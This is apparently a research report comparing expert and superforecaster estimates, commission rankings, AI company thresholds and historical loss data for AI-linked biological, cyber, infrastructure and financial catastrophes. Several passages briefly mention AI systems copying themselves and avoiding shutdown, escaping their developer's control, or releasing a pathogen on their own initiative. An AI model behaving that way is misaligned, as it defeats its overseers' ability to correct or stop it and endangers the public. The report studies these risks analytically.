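Parry and colleagues compared participants' forecasts with the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit, that tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. The median forecaster expected 12% of people with only internet access to complete the three most important tasks, and 27% of those who also had language models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists expected 30% and 40%. This could mean that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of the subject, but the groups of forecasters were small and the differences between them could be due to chance.

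Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They said their median would be 0.7% if a repeat of the trial with newer models found that 25% of people with language models succeeded, against 5% without. So they thought a fivefold improvement in laboratory success would roughly double the risk of an outbreak. This is plausible, because someone who wants to cause an epidemic needs much more than success at three laboratory tasks.

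No published forecast estimates the chance that a cyberattack or a power failure will kill 100,000 people, so these numbers have no equivalent for the other pathways. The closest cyber study, GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (2026), measures financial damage. In it, a small group of experts gave estimates under which AI raises expected annual damage two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Those multipliers are similar to the fivefold rise in the biorisk study. This evidence is thin, but it suggests that experts don't see AI as helping either kind of attacker much more than the other.

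### The death of a tenth of humanity

The LEAP panel also considered a catastrophe in which AI leads to the death of more than 10% of the people alive within five years. With today's population, that is more than 800 million deaths. The median expert's answers depended strongly on how fast AI advances:

| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
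| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

With rapid progress, the forecast risk is five times as high over the longer periods and about twelve times as high up to 2030. Optimists and pessimists both argued that faster progress leaves less time for governments and society to adapt, but they disagreed about whether a disaster could get this big. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and frighten governments into taking protective measures.

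Combining the two rows into one overall forecast requires a probability for each scenario, which an earlier report on the panel did not properly provide. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* points out that the researchers had asked what share of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" as the best description of progress, then reported the answer as the probability of rapid progress. The two numbers can differ widely, because if every panelist were 60% sure that progress had been rapid, all of them might choose "rapid". The institute corrected its report.

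Another critique, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's …* (2025), argues that even the slowest scenario in that earlier report described something close to human-level AI. If the critique is right and the ninth wave used the same scenario, the panel never considered a world in which AI stalls, so the forecast of 2% by 2100 does not apply to one.

In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance to a catastrophe of this size from any cause by 2100. The researchers calculated what share of the total risk each respondent attributed to AI. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Respondents disagreed partly because they classified catastrophes differently. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Others treated the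 main non-AI causes as substantial risks in their own right. If an AI system helped a government plan a nuclear strike, the first group might count the result as an AI catastrophe and the second as a nuclear one.

The published highlights don't divide the 10% by pathway. The best source for a comparison that includes biology is still the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made and debated forecasts from June to October 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The tournament used the same definition of catastrophe and defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The medians below are for 2100, and the experts in each row are specialists in that risk. The pathogen figures come from *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, which Williams wrote with the tournament's organisers.

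| Cause | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: experts | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.85% | 0.0018% | 0.01% |

Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe at 4%, higher than their estimates for AI or pathogens. Williams reports that every group in the tournament ranked biological risk below both AI and nuclear war at the very high thresholds of catastrophe and extinction.

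The superforecasters' estimates of biological risk also fell sharply for the most extreme outcomes. They gave a 4% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of humanity in five years, a 0.8% chance that it would kill more than 10%, and a 0.01% chance that it would cause extinction. Their forecast for AI fell only about sixfold between catastrophe and extinction. A disease that killed hundreds of millions of people would still probably leave survivors in isolated places.

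Users of Metaculus, another public forecasting site, ranked the risks similarly. In the *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), they forecast what would be the cause if the human population fell by at least 10% within five years. They gave biotechnology a 23% chance of being the cause, and a 7% chance that a biological catastrophe would go on to kill 95% of people. *Probability of AI-caused disaster* gives the corresponding figures for AI as 40% and 50%. Individual answers to the first AI question varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 15% to 75%.

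But "AI" in these forecasts isn't one of the four pathways, and it overlaps with biology because it includes loss of control. Some forecasters count a disaster more than once when categories overlap. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) estimated the chance that each of several calamities would kill more than a million people in one of the next ten years. If an AI invented a biological weapon and a country used it in a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and war. The group's highest estimates were 23% for war and 22% for a natural pandemic.

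Neither the tournament nor the Metaculus series includes a question about a cyberattack, blackout or financial crash killing a tenth of humanity. Forecasters would presumably rate these below an engineered pandemic, since a disease, unlike a computer worm, can kill people directly on every continent. This ranking is an inference from how the threats work, and nobody has asked a large panel to put numbers on it.

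### Why experts and superforecasters disagree

At the lowest threshold, superforecasters are slightly more pessimistic than experts (70% against 62%). For an engineered pathogen that kills a tenth of humanity, the biorisk experts' median in the tournament was almost four times the superforecasters'. For extinction from the same cause, it was a hundred times as high. Agreement between two groups about ordinary disasters is therefore a poor predictor of agreement about extreme ones.

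The gap in biology rests on only 14 experts, of whom eight were graduate students and only seven completed the final survey. The organisers recruited partly among people who study existential risk, and they don't claim that the group represents the field. The experts' answers are also hard to reconcile. They expected more biological attacks with at least 1,000 deaths by 2050 than superforecasters did. Their median forecast for attacks with over 100,000 deaths by then was zero, yet they saw a 3% chance of an engineered pathogen killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Williams suggests that some participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular routes. Another possibility is that they had in mind a route that the questions left out, such as an AI that releases a pathogen on its own initiative.

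*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, from the Forecasting Research Institute, describes an attempt to resolve the disagreement over AI through adversarial collaboration, in which people with opposing views jointly look for evidence that would change their minds. In April and May 2023, 11 "skeptics", nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with 11 "concerned" experts. Both groups estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or an unrecoverable collapse, by 2100. The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that the arguments weren't what had moved them.

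The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each side could summarise the other's case well. This is moderate evidence that they didn't disagree because they hadn't listened to one another. They also didn't disagree mainly about the next few years. The researchers looked for cruxes, questions with an answer by 2030 that would change people's forecasts for 2100. One of the best was whether evaluators would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Learning the answer would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides' forecasts.

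The two groups agreed on more than is apparent from their headline figures. Both thought AI would probably outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with skeptics giving this a 90% chance and concerned participants 88%. The skeptics gave a 30% chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450.

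The disagreement reflected different ways of reasoning about things that have never happened. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned group started from the fact that many large animals died out after humans arrived. Test scores and incident reports cannot easily settle that dispute, so for the four pathways, evidence over the next few years should help more with forecasts of ordinary disasters than with forecasts of extinction.

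### How earlier forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had done about equally well overall, and that both had clearly beaten educated members of the public. This record gives no strong reason to prefer the superforecasters' figures to the experts', or the reverse. The questions covered only about three years, so the results are weak evidence of who is right about 2100.

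According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, language models did much better than experts and superforecasters expected on three standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters were further off. In 2025, a separate group of forecasters also underestimated progress on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* attributes this partly to forecasters not extending existing trends. Many had also assumed that AI companies would hesitate to publish high scores that might alarm people. The same forecasters slightly overestimated progress on a test of software repair, predicting 88% when the result was 81%.

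In the laboratory trial, by contrast, forecasters expected models to help novices much more than they actually did. If both patterns hold, experts tend to underestimate how quickly models will pass tests and overestimate how much a given model will help someone in practice. These errors partly cancel out, so it is hard to say whether current forecasts of harm are too high or too low.

Only a few questions about actual harm have closed. In *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (May 2023), dschwarz and will_aldred asked Metaculus users whether such a disaster would be widely attributed to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The forecasters gave it about a 1% chance, and it didn't happen. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) set a much lower threshold. An attack that disrupted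 critical infrastructure in one of 19 major countries could count if it caused a two-hour outage or a loss of more than $1 million, and if credible sources linked it to both AI and a state. The last forecast from the 67 participants was 4%, and no such attack had occurred by the deadline of 1 July 2026.

The forecasters were right both times, but these were easy tests. If the real chance of the second event had been 20%, it would still not have happened four times out of five. The 4% was also the final figure before the question closed, when there was hardly any time left for an attack. Both questions were about attacks, so they didn't test the LEAP panel's expectation that AI will cause serious accidents in the systems it helps to run.

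In late 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave an 80% chance that an AI malfunction would cause at least 100 deaths or $1 billion of damage before 2032. They gave a 40% chance to one that would cause at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion of damage, up from the 25% that *Probability of AI-caused disaster* had recorded earlier. They gave an 11% chance that a cyberattack on AI systems would cause a significant American blackout before 2028.

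## Rankings by commissions, governments and AI companies

Commissions, governments and AI companies also compare these dangers, and their lists can shape budgets and safety rules. The most recent list came out in October 2026, when the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 people convened by the medical journal *The Lancet*, named 17 catastrophic threats to health between 2025 and 2100. The commissioners placed the malicious use of AI in the top level with nuclear war, as a possible cause of human extinction. They placed natural pandemics one level lower, with smoking and obesity. But the extinction probabilities they give for AI come from the 2022 forecasting tournament, so their list is not an independent opinion.

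### How the Commission counted lost health

The Commission measures harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. *The Lancet* published the standard worldwide count in *Global incidence, prevalence, years lived with disability (YLDs), disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs)* (2024), which uses this sum:

DALYs = years of life lost to early death + years lived with disability

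If a woman who could have expected to reach 85 dies at 60, the loss is 25 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Years lived with a disability are weighted by its severity, so ten years with a condition that takes away a fifth of full health count as two DALYs. In 2021 the world lost 2.88 billion DALYs to disease and injury.

Most threats had to account for at least one billion DALYs by 2100 to make the list. Dockrill (2026) reports in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity* that the commissioners equate this with two COVID-19 pandemics. The threshold is low for a common illness but very high for a sudden disaster. Spread evenly over 75 years, a billion DALYs is about 13 million a year, or less than half a percent of the 2021 total. Blackouts would have to kill more than 33 million people to qualify, if each death meant losing 30 years of healthy life.

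DALYs also don't measure financial losses. GovAI's $100 billion blackout would count only through the deaths and illness it caused, and a computer worm that cost just as much without hurting anyone would not count at all. A financial crisis would count if it made people poorer and therefore sicker. Two of the 17 threats, income inequality and a collapse of international aid for health, do harm in roughly that way. The list has no separate entries for cyberattacks, blackouts or financial crashes, but a list based on DALYs could omit even the most expensive disasters.

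Most of the Commission's figures give a threat's "amenable burden", the difference between a plausible worst future and a plausible best one, rather than a forecast of the harm it will do. Christopher Murray, who co-chairs the Commission and directs the health research institute IHME, explained in an IHME podcast (2026) that governments may react to a forecast and so make it wrong, which is a serious problem over 75 years. The commissioners therefore looked at how countries had fared over the past 35 years or so, and asked what would happen if the whole world followed the best or the worst of them.

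No country has reduced obesity in that time, but some have kept the increase small while others have seen it rise sharply. The difference between those two paths is 23.1 billion DALYs by 2100, the largest on the list. Low education accounts for 16.1 billion, partly because the children of educated mothers are more likely to survive.

Amenable burden is closer to tractability than to magnitude, because a terrible threat that no policy could change would have an amenable burden of zero. But amenable burden doesn't fully measure tractability, because it leaves out the cost of getting from the worst path to the best. Dockrill also points out that the burdens can't be added together, since the same heart attack could count under obesity, smoking and high blood pressure.

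This method works best for conditions that change slowly. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050*, an earlier forecasting study from the Global Burden of Disease project, says that its models of wars and natural disasters need improvement. For such events, it recommends extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that estimates how often rare extremes occur. It cites one such estimate, a 2–3% chance each year of a pandemic at least as large as COVID-19.

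If that rate stayed constant, there would be a 78–90% chance of at least one such pandemic in 75 years, and the average number would be around two. Two pandemics the size of COVID-19 would be enough to reach the Commission's threshold, and the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* warns that a natural pandemic could be worse than COVID-19. The historical record alone can therefore justify including natural pandemics, but it can't justify including AI.

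### Malicious AI beside nuclear war

Murray told IHME that the commissioners couldn't build statistical models for either of the two top-ranked threats. Only two nuclear weapons have ever struck a city, but there is a record of near misses. Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* quotes the Commission's count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. AI has caused no major catastrophe, so the commissioners used the opinions of experts, superforecasters and ordinary citizens to assess that threat.

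The Lancet Commission's report puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.4% according to superforecasters and 3% according to AI specialists. Anderson (2026), in *Is The World Ending?*, traced both numbers to the tournament, so the report doesn't independently confirm the tournament's results.

The numbers also come from forecasts made in 2022, so they can't reflect later changes in opinion. Murray recalled that when the Commission began work three years ago, people laughed at the idea that someone might use AI to build biological weapons. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, which appeared before the final report, still called malicious AI a "wildcard". Murray says nobody considers the threat fringe today.

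Anderson cites Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic and puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That is over three times what the tournament's specialists gave for the whole century, though it is one man's opinion, and people who work on AI alignment probably worry more than most. The commissioners report "wide divergence" among forecasters, according to CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100*.

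The probabilities also don't match the name of the threat. "Malicious use" suggests a person with bad intentions, but the passages that Common Dreams quotes also include loss of control, in which an AI system might gain access to financial networks and key infrastructure. The other examples are biological weapons, autonomous nuclear weapons, and ransomware against health care and financial institutions. Biological, cyber, infrastructure and financial scenarios therefore all fall under one threat, so its top ranking can't be used to rank them against each other.

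In the tournament, the superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens was only about a fortieth of their figure for AI, so the 0.4% is not the chance of extinction from an AI-designed disease, though it is especially easy to misread that way. The top two threats also overlap, because the Commission's list of ways a nuclear conflict might begin includes AI using nuclear weapons.

CNN reports that malicious AI could cause the loss of about 10.4 billion healthy years of life by 2100. The journalists describe this as about the same as natural pandemics and obesity, although the figure for obesity is more than twice as large. They add that the AI estimate is theoretical, while the one for obesity is based on more data. Very different risks can also produce the same total. If each of the roughly 8 billion people alive lost 50 healthy years in an extinction, the loss would be around 400 billion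 years, and a 2.6% chance of that is an expected loss of 10.4 billion. Twenty-one pandemics the size of COVID-19 would cause about the same loss but leave almost everyone alive, so a government might reasonably care much more about one of these than the other.

Dockrill reports that the commissioners left out asteroid strikes and supervolcanoes because neither is likely this century. They also left out "mirror life", hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary living things, because nobody has created it and they thought it too early to put numbers on the danger. They included AI, although nobody has built an AI system capable of killing everyone either. It is fair to treat the two differently, because AI already exists and is improving quickly, and forecasters have at least put numbers on its danger. Even so, the Commission excluded one of the most extreme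 biological scenarios for a lack of evidence that did not rule out AI.

Malicious AI ranks above natural pandemics because the Commission put any threat with "extinction potential" in the top tier if its probability wasn't negligible, whatever its expected loss. A journal editorial published with the report calls the likelihood of both top threats low. If threats were ranked by amenable burden, obesity would be well ahead of AI. The commissioners say that they aren't ranking threats for policy, and Murray describes the main message as the number of large threats that governments must manage at once. Read that way, the list gives a good reason to prepare for AI catastrophes, but almost no help in deciding whether they deserve more money than pandemics.

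### Hazard lists that governments use

The US Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency commissioned a similar comparison from RAND, an American research organisation, two years earlier. RAND (2024) assessed six hazards: AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Its pandemic category covers natural outbreaks and those that result from synthetic biology, the deliberate redesign of living things. The Lancet Commission, by contrast, lists only natural pandemics and puts AI-made biological weapons under AI.

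An epidemic of an AI-designed virus would therefore fit under two of RAND's headings and one of the Commission's. If that scenario accounts for much of the danger, moving it from one heading to another could change which heading looks worse. RAND has no separate headings for cyberattacks, blackouts or financial crises, which are three of the four pathways in this report. That is understandable in a study of global catastrophe, since most such events would be local or temporary.

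Britain's *National Risk Register* has a lower threshold for inclusion and covers all four kinds of event. Officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario" for each risk and score its likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. The impact score includes deaths, economic cost and disruption to essential services, among other harms. In the 2023 edition, a pandemic scored 4 for likelihood (a 5–25% chance) and 5 for impact. Cyberattacks on infrastructure also scored 4 for likelihood, but a moderate 3 for impact. Failure of the national electricity transmission system scored 5 for impact and lower than a pandemic for likelihood. The financial entries concern technical failures and cyberattacks at banks and other institutions that handle payments, which are much narrower events than a financial crisis.

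The equal likelihood scores for pandemics and cyberattacks are misleading, because officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but deliberate attacks over only two. A 5–25% chance works out to about 1–6% a year for pandemics and about 2.5–13% a year for cyberattacks, which is more than twice as high.

The difference is bigger than the impact scores show. The highest of the five levels starts at just over 1,000 deaths, so a disaster that barely reaches it gets the same score for deaths as the register's worst-case pandemic, which kills up to 840,000 people in Britain.

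AI has no score of its own in the 2023 edition. The government treated it as a "chronic" risk, a long-term development that can make other events more likely or more harmful. This is a sensible way to avoid counting the same disaster twice, since a cyberattack is still a cyberattack whether or not the attacker used AI. But readers can't see how much of any score is due to AI, so the register can help to compare the size of the four dangers but not how much AI adds to each.

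The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al.) groups risks by how they arise (misuse, malfunctions, and wider effects on society such as changes to the job market) and does not rank them. It discusses cyberattacks and biological weapons separately under misuse, but gives neither infrastructure failure nor financial crisis its own section. The evidence is so uneven that a single ranking by severity would suggest more knowledge than anyone has. But governments with limited budgets still have to choose which risks to prioritize, and the report leaves that choice to them.

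### Which dangers have thresholds

AI companies make the narrower choice of which abilities to test for before they release a model. Several have also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company has committed to stronger safeguards. A threshold describes what a model can do, so a model can cross one without anyone being harmed.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it gives a novice meaningful help to make a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert create a dangerous new one, or could do all the work without people. In cyber, a model reaches High if it removes obstacles to carrying out attacks on a large scale, and Critical if it could find and exploit unknown flaws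 in many well-defended systems without human help.

In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cyber. The Critical levels for cyber and biology describe different abilities, and OpenAI's framework doesn't equate them in expected deaths or dollars, so the designation doesn't show that OpenAI now considers cyberattacks a greater danger than pandemics. A model rated only High in biology could pose the greater risk if a single success could start an epidemic. The designation is good evidence that AI's hacking skills have reached a level OpenAI considered extreme. The damage depends on who can use the model and how quickly defenders repair the flaws it finds.

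Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds are CB-1, for help with known kinds of weapon, and CB-2, for help with new kinds, which could do far more harm. The October 2024 version of the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy* listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate and set no formal threshold for them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 has thresholds for biological and cyber misuse, and another for harmful manipulation of people's beliefs and behaviour.

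None of these frameworks has a threshold specifically for blackouts or financial crises. A cyber threshold covers part of the infrastructure risk, because a model that can break into well-defended systems may be able to break into a power company. But it doesn't cover accidents, since a test of hacking skill doesn't measure whether a model used by a grid operator will misjudge demand.

OpenAI's criteria help explain the gap. OpenAI sets a threshold for an ability only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. "Net new" is close in meaning to "uplift".

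A financial crisis could easily be severe enough to warrant a threshold, but the risk is much harder to measure in advance. The danger may come from many banks using similar models, even if each model works properly by itself. A company can test whether its model explains a laboratory procedure, but it can't test how every bank in the world will react at the same time. The lack of a threshold is therefore weak evidence that the companies consider financial crises unlikely or minor, because they may just have no good test for them.

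Lawmakers have chosen similar dangers. The safety chapter of the European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (July 2025) names four systemic risks that companies that sign it must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Cyber offence includes attacks on critical infrastructure. Companies must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include harm to critical sectors and to economic security, so companies must consider infrastructure accidents and financial trouble, but they don't always have to assess them as they do cyber and biological attacks.

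California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that AI will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of property damage. That financial threshold is a hundredth of the one in the LEAP survey. The AI must contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

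The law is therefore stricter about biology than about cyber. A model that gives expert help to someone who makes a biological weapon falls within the definition. The cyberattack clause doesn't seem to apply if a model helps a criminal gang write a worm while the gang directs each step, even if the damage runs to billions. A bank failure caused by many similar models would probably fall outside the definition too, because it wouldn't involve a weapon, a crime or an escape.

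| Framework or law | Biological | Cyber | Infrastructure accidents | Financial crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | High and Critical | High and Critical | No threshold | No threshold |
| Anthropic | CB-1 and CB-2 | No formal threshold in 2024 | No threshold | No threshold |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Threshold | Threshold | No threshold | No threshold |
| EU code | Must assess | Must assess | Example to consider | Example to consider |
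| SB 53 | Expert-level help | Attacks without human oversight | Not named | Not named |

The entries on biology are similar across all five rows, but they are not independent judgements. Companies read one another's frameworks, and legislators consult the same researchers as the companies do. All five also focus on what one developer's model can do, which favours dangers that can begin with a single user and a single model. Bank supervisors and grid regulators have their own rules for the financial and infrastructure pathways, and a list of AI thresholds would not include those rules, however strict they were.

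## What past disasters show about how large each kind can become

Which risks experts list as catastrophic depends heavily on how bad they expect each event to be, and past disasters are the most direct evidence of that. They show how much harm each kind of event has done and what stopped it from doing more, though not how likely AI is to cause one. Epidemics have killed far more people than the other kinds of disaster. The 2008 financial crisis and COVID-19 had comparable economic costs, while the worst cyberattacks and blackouts cost a small fraction as much.

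### The largest events on record

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) gives a range of 20 to 100 million deaths for the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920. It uses a figure of 32 million, nearly 2% of the people then alive. The World Health Organization (2022) estimated that 14.9 million more people died in 2020 and 2021 than would have been expected without the COVID-19 pandemic. The International Monetary Fund projected in January 2022 that the pandemic would cost the world $13.8 trillion in lost output by the end of 2024.

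Cyber losses are much smaller. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) lists 24 cyber events since 1998 that each hit many victims and cost at least $800 million. In 2025 dollars, NotPetya cost $13 billion. The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty security software update accidentally crashed Windows computers around the world, cost $1.7 billion, though expert estimates ranged from $1 billion to $5.4 billion.

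Two email worms, SoBig in 2003 and MyDoom in 2004, rank above NotPetya on the list. Johansmeyer puts the cost of each at about $73 billion, but he chose those figures largely because they agreed with the estimates of one firm, Mi2g, which published no method and whose critics accused it of spreading fear. Other estimates for MyDoom go as low as $4 billion. If Mi2g exaggerated, the most expensive cyberattack on record may have cost much less than $73 billion, and NotPetya may be close to the top.

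The blackout of August 2003 cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The two governments' *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) put the American cost at $4–10 billion. G. Brooke Anderson and Michelle Bell's *Lights Out* (2012) estimated that about 90 more people died than usual in New York City. On 28 April 2025, almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Press reports linked at least seven deaths to the outage, and the Spanish employers' federation CEOE estimated a loss of €1.6 billion.

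The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2013 that the 2008 financial crisis may have cost the United States from several trillion dollars to more than $10 trillion in lost output. Financial crises also cause deaths indirectly. *Economic suicides in the Great Recession in Europe and North America* (Reeves, McKee and Stuckler, 2014) estimated at least 10,000 additional suicides.

| Event | Deaths | Economic loss | Source |
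|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 20–100 million | No agreed figure | Marani and colleagues |
| COVID-19 | 14.9 million in 2020–21 | $13.8 trillion by 2024 | World Health Organization; International Monetary Fund |
| NotPetya, 2017 | None documented | $13 billion | Johansmeyer |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 | None documented | $1.7 billion | Johansmeyer |
| North American blackout, 2003 | About 90 in New York City | $4–10 billion in the US | Anderson and Bell; task force |
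| Iberian blackout, 2025 | At least 7 | €1.6 billion in Spain | Press reports; CEOE |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | At least 10,000 suicides | Several trillion to over $10 trillion in the US | Reeves and colleagues; GAO |
| Flash crash, 2010 | None documented | Almost $1 trillion, mostly for under half an hour | Chin |

The money column mixes different kinds of loss. Lost output is never recovered, while most of the flash crash's "loss" was a fall in share prices that reversed the same afternoon. Even allowing generously for these differences, cyber catastrophes look modest. *What Does Cyber Catastrophe Cost* (2026) puts the total cost of all cyber catastrophes since 1998 at about $350 billion after inflation, against $635.8 billion for natural disasters in 2024 alone. NotPetya didn't ruin even Ukraine, the country it targeted. The Ukrainian finance minister's "boldest assumption" was a loss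 of 0.5% of GDP, or about $560 million, according to The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*.

### Heavy tails and the tail exponent

The largest event so far is a poor guide to the largest possible one, especially when losses have a heavy tail. In Johansmeyer's list, five of the 24 events account for about two-thirds of the financial losses. Death tolls from epidemics are even more uneven. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median death toll was 76,000, but the average was 4.9 million because a few plagues killed far more people than the rest.

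Statisticians often describe such a tail with a power law. The chance that a loss X is at least as large as x is

P(X ≥ x) = C·x^(−α)

where C is a constant and α is the tail exponent. Whenever the loss grows tenfold, its probability falls by a factor of 10^α. A small exponent means a heavy tail. Suppose a loss of at least $10 billion has a 20% chance of happening each year:

| Loss of at least | Yearly chance if α = 0.7 | Yearly chance if α = 2 |
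|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 20% | 20% |
| $100 billion | 4% | 0.2% |
| $1 trillion | 0.8% | 0.002% |

Two analysts who agreed about the $10 billion losses could disagree 400-fold about the trillion-dollar ones.

The exponent also determines whether the expected loss is finite. If α is 0.7, an event ten times larger is only five times rarer, so losses between $100 billion and $1 trillion add twice as much to the expected loss as those between $10 billion and $100 billion. Each further tenfold band adds twice as much as the one before, so the expected loss is infinite. In practice, the average of past losses never settles, because each new record makes it jump.

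Real losses are finite, because an epidemic can't kill more people than there are and a computer worm can't destroy more than the world owns. But with an exponent of 0.7, raising the maximum possible loss tenfold roughly doubles the expected loss, however rarely anything comes near that maximum. For a risk like this, what would keep the worst case from growing matters much more than the historical average.

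### What four centuries of epidemics imply

Marani and colleagues assembled records of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, of which 182 had known death tolls and durations. They fitted a distribution to intensity, the share of the world's population that an epidemic kills per year, rather than to total deaths, and found a tail exponent of 0.71. This means an epidemic ten times as intense was about a fifth as common.

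They then combined this curve with the number of new epidemics in each period, which has varied ninefold. An epidemic as intense as the great influenza would be expected once every 91 years at the rate of new epidemics around 1918, and about once every 400 years at the rate from 2000 to 2019. Both calculations use the same severity curve, so the whole difference comes from how often epidemics start.

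For COVID-19, Marani and colleagues' method gives a return period of 59 years, or about a 1.7% chance a year, close to the 2–3% that the Global Burden of Disease project cited. Both figures are rough estimates. Marani and colleagues had only the deaths reported up to mid-2021, and the World Health Organization's later count would make the pandemic about three times as intense, and therefore rarer. Their paper also gives a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime, but they first multiplied its intensity by eight to represent a world that did nothing to slow the virus. Without that adjustment, the same formula gives about 82%.

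Cirillo and Taleb studied epidemics since 429 BC and found an even heavier tail, with an exponent of about 0.62. They set the world's population as the upper limit on deaths, transformed the data so that they could use standard methods for unlimited losses, and then transformed the results back. For epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths, this gave an average of 20.1 million deaths, against 13.9 million in the raw records, which means the raw average underestimates the expected toll by almost a third.

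Only about 25 of the 72 epidemics killed more than 200,000 people, so the exponent is very uncertain. The standard error that Cirillo and Taleb report implies a rough 95% range from 0.4 to 1.7. Across that range, an epidemic ten times larger could be anywhere from about two and a half to 46 times rarer. They tested their result by randomly changing each death toll by up to 20%, and the tail stayed heavy. This is a useful check for errors in the recorded tolls, but it can't account for epidemics that nobody recorded.

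Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, questions whether the tail follows a power law. He reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a lognormal distribution could fit them equally well. A lognormal curve can resemble a power law over a wide range, but it eventually falls faster and has a finite mean. The choice of distribution has little effect on the estimated chance of another COVID-19 but an enormous effect on that of an epidemic that kills a tenth of humanity, and 25 data points are too few to show which distribution is right.

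Marani and colleagues also excluded every epidemic after 1945, along with any that vaccines or treatments had ended. This made sense for studying how diseases behave without medical intervention. But applying the curve to the present assumes that modern medicine makes no difference to severity, which may be too pessimistic for diseases that vaccines can stop quickly. The data also leave out HIV, which has killed more than 40 million people, because that epidemic is still going.

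### Do cyber losses follow the same curve?

There have been few large cyberattacks to study, so Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026) studied small ones instead in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*. They used a language model to search insurance claims from 2020 to 2024 for events with at least two victims, and found more than 150. They measured each event's size by its number of victims, adjusted for how many claims they had from each year. The tail exponent was 0.74, so an event ten times larger was about 5.5 times rarer.

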